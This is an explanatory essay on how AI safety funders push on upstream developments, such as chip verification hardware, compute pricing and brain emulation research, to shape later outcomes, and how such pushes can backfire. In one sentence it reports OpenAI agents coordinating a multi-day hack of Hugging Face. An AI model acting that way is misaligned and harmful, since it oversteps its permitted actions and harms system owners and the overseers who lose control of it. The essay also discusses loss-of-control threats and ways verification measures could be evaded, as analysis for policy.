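# Indirect leverage in AI safety: pushing on upstream developments to change later outcomes

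## What does it mean to push on an upstream development?

Indirect leverage means working on one thing in order to change another that comes later. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, some funders and advocates fund things like ways of tracking computing power, security features inside chips, or courses that train new researchers. They do so because they expect these to make some later result more likely, rather than for their own sake. An *upstream development* is the thing they push on, whether a technology, a rule, an institution or a workforce. The *target outcome* is the later result they want.

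Direct work aims at the target itself. A campaigner who wants a legal limit on the most dangerous AI training can ask legislators for one. An upstream funder instead pays engineers to build verification features into chips, believing that no government will accept a limit unless it can check that its rivals are complying. The distinction is not sharp, since a training limit is itself only a means of avoiding catastrophe. A workable test is whether the funder would still pay if the later outcome were impossible. A chipmaker that adds a lock to keep out hackers would still pay for it if there were no chance of a treaty, but a foundation that funds the same lock in the hope of a treaty would not.

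### Chips, companies and the feared catastrophes

Developers train an AI model by running a learning program over enormous amounts of data until the model performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to training: data, algorithms and computing power, or *compute*. Researchers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. AI chips, which descend from graphics cards, are the high-end data-centre processors that perform these operations. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and training a top model takes thousands of them. *Frontier AI companies*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models.

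People who want to govern AI often focus on compute because chips, unlike data and code, are physical objects that can't easily be copied. They can be counted, they can be withheld from buyers, and they are housed in large buildings that use a lot of power. A handful of firms also control key steps in making them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments could use compute to see who is building what, steer resources and enforce rules. But they acknowledge that some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may need too little compute to be detected this way.

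The funders are worried about catastrophes. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors, and its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* lists AI-aided cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, developers losing control of autonomous systems, and an arms race between states. Longview's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* adds the possibility that AI lets a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, cites the public statement in which AI company chiefs and leading researchers placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Loss of control has lately become less hypothetical. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing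 AI models.

### One chain, from grant to treaty

A grant round from late 2024 shows how much has to go right for an upstream push to work. Three donors put up $4.1 million for research on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. This device is a secure processor in a tamper-resistant casing that works alongside an AI chip and checks or enforces rules on how the chip is used. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, contributed $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson the rest. Two projects at the company Earendil were to receive a total of $1.34 million, Amodo Design $1.23 million, and four American universities about $1 million. The fund's stated purpose was to make agreements on advanced AI verifiable. That is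 a *theory of change*, the stated chain of causes by which an action should lead to the target outcome.

The device has to work even when the chip's owner wants to defeat it. The owner can take the chip apart, and a government that wants to cheat can hire good engineers to do so. Longview sorts adversaries by how much they fear exposure. An ordinary company is generally not looking for ways around the rules, and a state willing to cheat openly will probably defeat any casing. Longview is betting that the device will be useful against adversaries in between, which would cheat only if they could hide it. Against them, the device doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering isn't worthwhile.

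None of the grantees makes leading AI chips, so their designs reach the world's data centres only if Nvidia or a competitor adopts them, or if operators fit them to machines they already own. Longview asks applicants whether they will build something usable soon, prove a concept, settle a technical question for later developers, or write protocols for the software side. *Counterfactual impact* matters here, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some on-chip security features are already common because they help against hackers. A grant for a feature that a chipmaker would have built anyway has little counterfactual impact.

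Coverage must also be close to complete. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the computing that a country declares from making sure it has no other. Even a flawless device on every declared chip would not reveal a warehouse of undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A cheat might therefore use clusters of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too.

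Governments have to want a training limit, and no chip feature can make them want one. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will from the outset and treat building it as separate work. They do think that good verification could be a catalyst for agreements, and Baker and colleagues give the reason: a state that cannot trust others to hold back may refuse to hold back itself. Missing verification is therefore an obstacle to a treaty, though removing it would not necessarily produce one. Checking a limit may also be possible without new chips, since Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors with enough physical access can often stand in for chip features nobody has built yet. But rival governments may well refuse such intrusive inspections. A direct campaigner can fairly reply that political will is scarcer than verification technology and deserves the money.

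Even a treaty in force has to limit the right thing. Baker and colleagues say that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations doesn't establish whether that number is relevant to the danger. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, so a cap that was safe one year may not be safe the next. And since the chances of all these steps multiply, the whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step.

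### Why people take the longer route

Supporters of the detour begin with an argument about timing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted computation from forbidden. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. That research was still unfinished in April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed on-chip metering, proofs of what a training run did and hardware off-switches at the research stage, and these are the tools a treaty would need most.

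Political will can form quickly. Baker and colleagues recall that the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks moved governments, including rivals, to cooperate relatively fast. If an AI disaster did the same, work done beforehand would determine whether governments had tested tools ready to use or only a few sketches. This seems to be the best argument for funding that work early. But Longview asked for mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, and Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution, may arrive within the next few. A tool that takes five years could therefore come too late.

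Early work is also cheap. The whole flexHEG round cost about as much as one mid-sized grant from a large foundation today, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, once gave $154,801 to support research on AI governance and hardware security features at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Coefficient Giving argues more generally that money now is worth more than the same money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. But these small sums cover only the first steps. Manufacturing secure hardware for hundreds of thousands of chips would cost far more, and the theory depends on somebody else paying for it.

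People may have their own reasons to take an upstream step. AI developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model that a thief could copy as a file, so Longview expects them to want better hardware security whatever they think of treaties. American officials want to know where exported chips end up. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip companies might be able to sell to countries that are now off limits if they could show how buyers use the chips. An upstream step can therefore gain support from people who have never thought about extinction. But these allies may stop once they have what they want, or build a version that suits their own purposes. For example, a chip that can prove which country it is in satisfies an export official but reveals little about whether its owner is training something dangerous.

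Supporters also like that one step can serve several goals. Longview's call lists three for the same family of features: enforcing American export controls, protecting models from theft, and verifying a possible agreement between the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart observe that many of the tools would also work for domestic regulation, so the effort could be useful even without a treaty. These goals can conflict. Export controls could help the United States keep its lead, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a secure enough lead might make international cooperation unnecessary for a while. A funder who wants a treaty and an official who wants to keep the lead can therefore support the same chip feature while hoping for different outcomes.

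### Side effects and backfire

A theory of change describes the effects that its author intends. A *side effect* is any effect of an upstream development on the target outcome that does not run through the intended chain. Suppose Washington requires a monitoring feature in every AI chip that American companies sell abroad. The aim is for a later treaty to be able to cover the world's chips. But some foreign buyers will not want a device in their data centres that reports to another government, and they may switch to a supplier that leaves the feature out. Sastry and colleagues list this response, which they call decoupling, among the risks of governing compute. That supplier would then grow, putting more of the world's chips beyond the reach of any agreement.

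If that loss outweighs the gain, the push has made the target outcome less likely than if nobody had acted. This is a *backfire*, and it is worse than a break in the chain. If a prototype does not work or a chipmaker is not interested, the funder has only lost a grant. One cause of backfires is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technology coupling, where developing one technology tends to bring about another. Side effects can also help. For example, a feature that a funder pays for with a treaty in mind may keep a stolen model out of a terrorist's hands long before any treaty exists.

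### Who pays, and what they say the money is for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, is by far the largest funder in AI safety. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and the training and support of people in the field. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone.

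The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, gives rough figures for the field. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because the bulletin adds up public grant listings.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
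| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

These totals mix direct and upstream work. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution, pays for alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. That is direct work, and so is the £27 million Alignment Project at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. A $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on where AI is heading, is closer to upstream work, because better public information doesn't prevent disasters by itself but may lead to better decisions.

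Coefficient Giving has described its upstream aims publicly. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for technical mechanisms that improve the "efficacy or feasibility" of AI governance, such as compute governance. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, one of its grantmakers explains that staff now look for gaps, recruit a founder for each and help the new project start. One of the listed gaps is technology for verifying agreements.

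The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and draws mostly on Tallinn's money. It asks a panel of evaluators to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do if given to each applicant, and its method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches, and the hardware controls that might help enforce them. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

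Much of that went to groups that try to shape policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about $1.6 million each for the AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), $1 million for a technology and security centre at the think tank RAND, and between $0.5 million and $0.8 million each for the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Encode. Some of these sums depend on the recipient raising matching funds elsewhere.

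Scher and Thiergart wrote their study of verification at MIRI, and Baker works at RAND, so two of the fullest accounts of how chip features might lead to a treaty come from institutions that this funder supports. Baker and colleagues also name philanthropists among those who could pay for the research they recommend. They report many technical findings that a funder would not welcome, which suggests they are candid. But their optimism that more research money will solve the remaining problems should be checked by someone who is not seeking that money.

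## Where did the idea come from?

During China's Warring States era, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also taught threatened cities how to survive a siege, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. Anders Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies in order to limit the harm from others.

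AI safety funders got their version of the idea largely from Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote about AI that far exceeds human ability and the *control problem*, which is how to make sure such a system does what its makers want. He thought failure could be an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In chapter 14, he asked which technologies people should want sooner and which later.

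### Speed and order

Bostrom argues that people can influence when a technology arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then, even if its arrival is inevitable. Scientists often tell governments that blocking a line of research is futile because somebody else will pursue it. Bostrom notes that almost nobody raises this objection when a government offers more money, though it would apply just as well. He is still willing to grant that the research will happen anyway. His *technological completion conjecture* is that unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important capability that is possible.

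From this he gets *differential technological development*, a principle he had proposed in a 2002 paper: we should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. A push has to favour some technologies over others, because if everything went twice as fast, each technology would still arrive in a world just as prepared for it, and nothing would be gained.

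The order in which dangerous technologies arrive can matter more than the date. Bostrom considers both superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology dangerous. A well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both without help, because nanotechnology couldn't protect people from superintelligence. There could therefore be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology. In a note, Bostrom concedes that one could argue for the opposite order, since governments might learn to cooperate by facing the easier danger before the harder one arrives.

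Whether to hurry also depends on the type of risk. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike or a war between nuclear powers, builds up for as long as the world stays exposed to it. A *step risk* comes with a transition, like crossing a minefield, and going faster doesn't reduce it much. Bostrom leaned towards a later arrival of superintelligence because he judged the state risks low enough that a decade's delay would add little danger, while another decade of work on the control problem could make the transition a good deal safer.

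Bostrom made an exception for making people smarter, for instance through genetic selection. Smarter researchers would build AI sooner, but they would also make faster progress on control, which he thought depended more on insight and less on trial and error than building AI did. That premise looks weaker now, because much of today's alignment research consists of experiments that require capable models.

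### Copying a brain, and what might come out instead

Bostrom's main example is a funder who believes that AI will be very hard to control and that a software copy of a human mind would be easier to trust. He argues that these beliefs don't imply that the funder should pay for research on copying brains, although they seem to.

Copying a brain in software is called *whole brain emulation*. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom described how it might work. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed them through an array of microscopes. Software would reconstruct the connections between the neurons and combine them with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the resulting model. This would require very advanced equipment, but no new theory of how thinking works.

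The example includes two other routes to a machine mind. Programmers might design one from first principles, which Bostrom calls synthetic AI, or they might borrow some of the brain's tricks without reproducing an actual brain, which he calls neuromorphic AI. He thinks neuromorphic AI is probably the least safe of the three. Its builders could copy the brain's tricks without understanding them, so they might not know what they had made, and it wouldn't have human motives by default.

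Bostrom doubts three reasons for thinking emulation would be safer: that we know roughly what human minds can do, that a copied person would keep human motives, and that the change might come more slowly. Nobody knows how a copied mind would respond to being sped up and modified. Humans can be selfish and cruel, and even a good person might act differently when offered the chance to rule the world. Bostrom sees no clear reason why the change would be slower, and if it were, several rival powers might emerge, which he doesn't regard as an improvement.

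Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than any copied brain, so a world that begins with emulations would still face a second dangerous transition, to AI. The emulations could help with it. If they ran 100,000 times faster than people and their makers had a six-month lead, they could do 50,000 years of thinking about the control problem before a competitor appeared.

The larger difficulty is technology coupling, a term Bostrom credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. The unwanted technology may be a necessary precursor of the wanted one, or an obvious next step after it. Emulation research would produce detailed maps of the brain and better models of its circuits, which AI developers could use long before anyone had a complete emulation. A funder aiming for the best outcome might then get the worst, when doing nothing would have led to the second best, synthetic AI.

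### What the decision depends on

Bostrom gives the arithmetic for the two transitions in a note. Let p₁ be the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, and p₂ the chance that the later arrival of AI does, if the world has survived until then. The total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. Going straight to AI carries a single risk, which we can call q. Emulation first is safer only if

p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂ < q.

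Whether emulation first is safer depends heavily on q, as an example with invented numbers shows. If going straight to AI has a 40% chance of catastrophe (q) and the emulation step has a 10% chance, emulation first is safer as long as p₂ is below about 33%. The emulations would only have to cut the danger of AI by about a sixth. If q is 20% instead, p₂ has to be below about 11%, so the emulations would have to cut the danger almost in half. This is why Bostrom thinks the emulation path should attract only people who are quite pessimistic about humans handling AI by themselves.

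However, a funder can only shift the odds of which technology comes first. If q stays at 40% and p₁ at 10%, p₂ is 25%, and neuromorphic AI carries a 50% risk, then emulation first has a total risk of 32.5%. That is 7.5 percentage points better than synthetic AI, while neuromorphic AI is 10 points worse. A grant that takes probability away from synthetic AI therefore reduces the total risk only if it adds more than four points to emulation for every three it adds to neuromorphic AI. Below that ratio, the grant raises the total risk, even though emulation is the safest route.

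| The decision depends on | Favours pushing emulation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of going straight to AI (q) | High | Moderate or low |
| Risk of the emulation step (p₁) | Well below q | Close to q or above it |
| Risk of AI once emulations exist (p₂) | Far below q | About the same as q |
| What the extra research yields first | Emulation | Neuromorphic AI |
| Danger of neuromorphic AI | Little worse than synthetic AI | Much worse |
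| Timing if nobody pushes | Close, with AI slightly ahead | Far apart, or emulation ahead already |
| Best date for superintelligence | Neither very early nor very late | As late as possible |
| Several rival powers afterwards | Acceptable | Dangerous |
| Whose interests count | Mainly people alive today | Everyone who might ever live |

Some of these can reverse the decision on their own. If the emulation step is as dangerous as going straight to AI, no amount of later help from emulations can make up for it. If one technology is far ahead, the push cannot change which arrives first. It may only bring emulation forward, leaving less time to prepare, or only speed up neuromorphic AI.

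The last row depends on values. Most people alive today will be dead within a century unless something like superintelligence extends their lives. In a rough calculation, Bostrom supposes that 1% of people die each year and that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. Somebody who cares only about the present population might then accept a 21% risk to get superintelligence a year earlier, but that would be a terrible trade if future generations count equally.

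Bostrom doesn't reach a firm conclusion, but he suggests a way for supporters of emulation to give less help to AI developers. Better brain scanners would be safer to fund than better models of how neural circuits compute, because the scanners would be less useful for developing AI.

### Eth's nanoscale probes

Three years later, Daniel Eth (2017) took that suggestion a step further upstream in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Eth proposed speeding up the development of nanoscale neural probes, sensors small enough to record what happens inside and between the cells of a living brain. Much of the brain's information processing takes place at that scale, so Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without such probes. Neuromorphic AI needs only general principles, and developers could fill any gaps with algorithms of their own. If emulation needs the probes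 more than neuromorphic AI does, better probes should improve emulation's chances of arriving first.

The probes would also help neuromorphic AI arrive before synthetic AI, which needs no neuroscience. Eth responds that emulation and neuromorphic AI draw on similar research and would probably arrive close together, whereas synthetic AI might come much earlier or later. A few years' advantage rarely changes which technology comes first unless the race is close, so the probes would be more likely to turn a neuromorphic win into an emulation win than to turn a synthetic win into a neuromorphic one.

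This is ingenious, but it depends on several guesses all being right. Sandberg and Bostrom had argued in 2008 that emulation could do without nanotechnology, by combining automated slicing with laboratory experiments on neurons. If they were right, probes are not the bottleneck Eth thinks they are. Eth also assumes that the first emulations would be unusually ethical, because the public would want a say in whom to copy. But he acknowledges the economist Robin Hanson's scenario, in which employers copy whoever is most profitable and fiercer competition might make firms careless with AI.

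AI is now well ahead of brain emulation. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and as of late 2026 no team has emulated even a mouse's. Meanwhile, companies sell AI models that do skilled programming and advanced mathematics. Bostrom's estimate that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away has held up, but he hoped a push might influence whether emulation or AI came first, and the two are no longer close. By his own reasoning, a grant for emulation today would do little to change which comes first.

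The AI that arrived doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's categories. It runs on artificial neural networks, which grew out of early neuroscience, and much of its ability comes from large amounts of computing power. Bostrom had hoped for a system designed from first principles that its makers could prove theorems about.

### Is faster hardware good news?

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to computer hardware and tentatively concluded that faster progress is bad, because it brings superintelligence closer and leaves less time to solve the control problem. With enough hardware, programmers can also make up for a lack of understanding by generating and testing huge numbers of designs and keeping whatever works.

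Rapid hardware progress also gives programmers less time to exploit each generation of chips. By the time somebody finds the right method for building AI, there may be far more computing power available than it needs. An AI that could draw on this surplus, called a *hardware overhang*, might improve very abruptly, leaving people less time to react. It would also be harder to contain because it could run on fewer machines. Small projects would have a better chance of winning, and Bostrom suspected that they would be less likely to solve the control problem. Others later used overhang as an argument for building AI sooner.

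These reasons haven't held up equally well. Small projects haven't caught up, because they can't afford to train a leading model. The worry about understanding seems more justified, because developers now build very capable models whose inner workings they only partly understand.

Bostrom saw some benefits too. An abrupt change would make it more likely that a single power ended up in charge, which might prevent later conflicts. Cheap computers had also made the Internet possible, and he might never have written the book without it. But he thought hardware was already good enough for most tools that help people communicate and deliberate.

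Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports two replies from Kenzi Amodei. One concerns Bostrom's view that waiting is fairly safe. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. Something must make it extremely rare for a star to produce a civilisation that spreads through space, an obstacle called the *Great Filter*. If it still lies ahead of us, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that spread across the galaxies would be as visible as a civilisation that did the same. Amodei infers that other dangers, especially those that come before AI, deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them, which would make delay riskier.

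The argument is weaker than it first appears. The filter may already be behind us, for example if life rarely begins. One member of the reading group also objected that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space.

Amodei also questions whether we already have enough hardware. People in the nineteenth century probably felt that they had plenty of machines, and people in the 1960s that they had plenty of computing power. If nobody could have predicted the benefits of past progress, it's hard to be confident that most of the benefits have already arrived. This is a fair point against Bostrom's confidence, but it doesn't address his main concern, which is the time left to solve the control problem.

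Bostrom doubted that anyone had much leverage over hardware progress. He still thought it worth working out the *sign* of such a factor (whether more of it is good or bad) in case someone later found a way to influence it. The American chip export controls that began in 2022 provide some leverage, though they affect who gets the hardware more than how fast it improves.

### Second-guessing

The couplings so far have run through technology, but a push can also work through people's reactions. Bostrom is wary of anyone who relies on that. His example comes from Eric Drexler, an early champion of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler reasoned that nanotechnology is very dangerous and that making it safe will take long, serious preparation. Society won't begin to prepare until it takes the prospect seriously, and it won't do that until a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early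 will take longer to succeed, because it has less to build on, and this leaves more years for preparation. He concluded that the danger was a reason to start the research at once.

Bostrom calls this a *second-guessing argument*. Such an argument treats other people as irrational and tries to exploit their biases to get a better response than an honest case would. He also includes the argument that we should welcome small disasters because they frighten people into preventing large ones. He points out in a note that the same reasoning could support preventing small disasters, since they might make us careful enough to avoid the medium-sized ones needed to frighten us into preventing large ones.

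Nobody can predict how a message will travel through public debate. Bostrom doesn't think this defeats the strategy, since a strategist could act on the near-term effects and treat later ones as random. He worries more about trust. If everyone tries to outwit everyone else, people can no longer tell what others really think, and honest warnings become less persuasive.

One commenter on Grace's notes suggested advancing robotics, which the commenter considered low-risk, because impressive robots would make the public take AI risk more seriously. By contrast, people can build verification tools before a crisis without causing or welcoming one.

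### A narrower principle for a wider audience

In 2022 *Differential technology development*, by Jonas Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues, restated Bostrom's principle for people who set research budgets and regulate technology. Sandbrink and his colleagues explained in a forum post, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, that the idea was already familiar, but only within a limited community. Open Philanthropy paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research.

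Bostrom's wording divides technologies into harmful and beneficial ones, but many are both. The new definition is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." A policymaker starts with a specific risk and looks for a technology that would reduce it if it arrived early enough. That might be a safety technology, which modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. It might be a defensive technology, which leaves the risky one as it is but limits the damage, as a vaccine does. Or it might be a substitute that provides the same benefit with less danger, such as solar power.

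The claims also grew more modest. In the original version of *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a "responsible innovation principle". By December 2023 they were calling it a "consideration", one of several that could suggest options for fuller review. They dropped Bostrom's term from the title when they published the work in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). In every version they say that the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and that both are sometimes possible.

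In his chapter, Sandberg gives examples of both success and failure. Governments and companies backed solar panels for decades while they were uncompetitive, and the price has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped. People have been worse at foreseeing how research will be used. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to develop the stealth bomber. Even a sound safety technology can fail in use. The United States fitted its nuclear weapons with coded locks, but the armed forces resented them, and for years the code may have been a row of zeros.

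Sandberg concludes that the approach suits technologies that act directly on a problem and is less reliable for general-purpose ones, whose effects spread in too many directions to predict. This counts against the brain emulation plan, whose benefit is several steps away. He also sees an advantage in having many independent funders, since a good project needs only one of them to recognise its value. However, this also makes it easier for a harmful project to get funded, since only one funder has to mistake it for a good one.

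## How can an upstream push raise the risk it was meant to lower?

Bostrom's imagined funder pays for brain emulation and may get neuromorphic AI instead. That plan has one unwanted path beside the intended one, but most upstream pushes have several, and a push can backfire even when every step of its theory of change works. Adding up the effects is easy if each is a fixed number, but harder if they are decisions by competing companies or governments, which change their behaviour when their situation changes. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such competitions, and in 2026 two of these researchers reported what happened when people played one of the models as a game for money.

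### Adding up the paths

A causal path is a chain of effects leading from the upstream development to the target outcome. Each link has a strength, which is how much a change in one thing changes the next. Multiplying the links gives the strength of the path:

total effect = change in the upstream development × the sum, over all paths, of the product of the links.

Suppose a grant makes it 10 percentage points more likely that AI chips will carry a verification feature. The feature raises the chance that governments can check a training limit by 40 points, and being able to check one raises the chance of a treaty by 25 points. Through this intended path, the feature raises the chance of a treaty by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 points. But the feature also makes a rival country 50 points more likely to build its own chips without it, which would lower the chance of a treaty by 30 points. This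 second path changes the chance of a treaty by 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15, or −15 points. Together, the two paths lower it by 5 points. Since the grant made the feature only 10 points more likely, the grant lowers the chance of a treaty by a tenth of that, or half a percentage point.

The result depends heavily on the last link. If the rival's chips lowered the chance of a treaty by less than 20 percentage points, the grant would help. Probably no one could estimate that drop to within 10 points, so a funder could be right about everything in its own plan and still not know whether the grant does good or harm.

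The sum also treats the paths as independent, but a treaty might be impossible once the rival has its own chips. The feature could then lead to a treaty only in the half of cases where the rival doesn't make its own, which cuts the intended path to 0.05 and doubles the loss to a full point. The sum assumes that a push ten times as large has ten times the effect, which is wrong if a treaty needs nearly every chip to carry the feature. It leaves out timing, although a treaty signed before the rival's factories open might survive their opening. It also assumes that pushing on the links doesn't change their strength, which is a poor assumption for companies in a race.

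### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

Suppose a government makes AI chips more expensive, as export controls do for some foreign buyers, hoping that developers will build less dangerous systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when that would help. In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which helps it avoid a disaster:

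p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and for safety. Performance is p, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B describe how productive the developer is, and α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, grow with compute. θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. It would be zero if capability made no difference, and negative if only safe products performed well, as may be true of self-driving cars.

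When compute gets more expensive, developers buy less of it, both for safety work and for making systems more capable. The cut in safety work makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems reduce that risk. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical competitors, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

If α = β = 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, so cutting all compute to a quarter halves both. The cut in safety work halves the odds of safety, while the drop in performance raises them by an amount that depends on θ. With starting odds of 9 to 1, the developer has a 10% risk of causing a disaster. If θ is 2, halving performance multiplies the odds by four, so overall they double to 18 to 1 and the risk falls to about 5%. If θ is 0.5, halving performance multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, so overall they drop to about 6.4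 to 1 and the risk rises to nearly 14%.

This example holds the split between safety and performance fixed. In the full model, developers can change the split when the price changes, so the size of the effect would differ. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the full model with algebra, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of settings. The condition on θ held in every case they tested, which is good evidence about the model but not a proof.

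Nobody has measured θ for dangerous AI. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless language models improved with size about as quickly as helpful ones, which suggests that cheap compute may not be bad for safety. But giving harmless answers is much easier than controlling a system smarter than its makers. θ could also rise as AI improves, in which case the same tax would do harm at first and good later.

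### Helping the more careful developer

A funder can back the developer that takes safety most seriously, as some have done with real companies, instead of slowing everyone down. Jensen and colleagues model this as a discount on compute for only one developer.

A modest discount on compute for one developer often makes a disaster more likely. The favoured developer buys more compute and builds a more capable system, which is harder to make safe if θ is high. Its competitor falls behind and may cut corners to stay in the race. A huge discount has the opposite effect. The competitor no longer has a realistic chance of winning, so the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%.

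Subsidising the more careful of two developers can raise the risk of disaster, depending on how much more careful it is. Suppose the two differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be. The less worried one is more sensitive to competition, so when its careful competitor gets a subsidy, it moves compute from safety to performance. The careful one may not be able to make up for this. If the less worried developer got the subsidy instead, it would face less pressure, and its careful competitor would not cut safety by much in response. Under many settings, the subsidy therefore does more good, or less harm, when it goes to the less careful developer, though sometimes the safest choice is to subsidise neither.

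The intuitive answer is right when the developers disagree strongly about how difficult safety is. If one thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the other.

Two of the model's assumptions are reasons to be careful with these results. First, Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize for winning has a fixed size. A developer that also wanted powerful AI for its own sake might spend its cheap compute on performance even without a serious competitor, and then the huge discount might not make the world safe. Second, the developers in the model care about safety only because a disaster would harm them. A company that cared about safety for its own sake would behave differently, and might publish methods its competitors could adopt, which the model leaves out.

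### Safer technology and bolder use

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. This is called *risk compensation*, where people take more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm.

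Risk compensation can occur without a competitor, as the essay *Notes on risk compensation* shows with a model of a single AI lab. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, then the lab chooses the capability C of the system it builds. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The lab gets C + k if everyone survives and nothing otherwise, where k is the value it places on a world without its AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, which makes the chance of survival e^(−1 + k/S). If S is below k, its best choice is to build no AI.

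With k = 1, one unit of safety work is too little to make AI worth building, so everybody survives. With two units, the lab builds a system of capability 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. With four units, it builds one of capability 3, and the chance is 47%. The outsiders' work makes any given system safer, but the overall risk rises because the lab responds by building more capable systems. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

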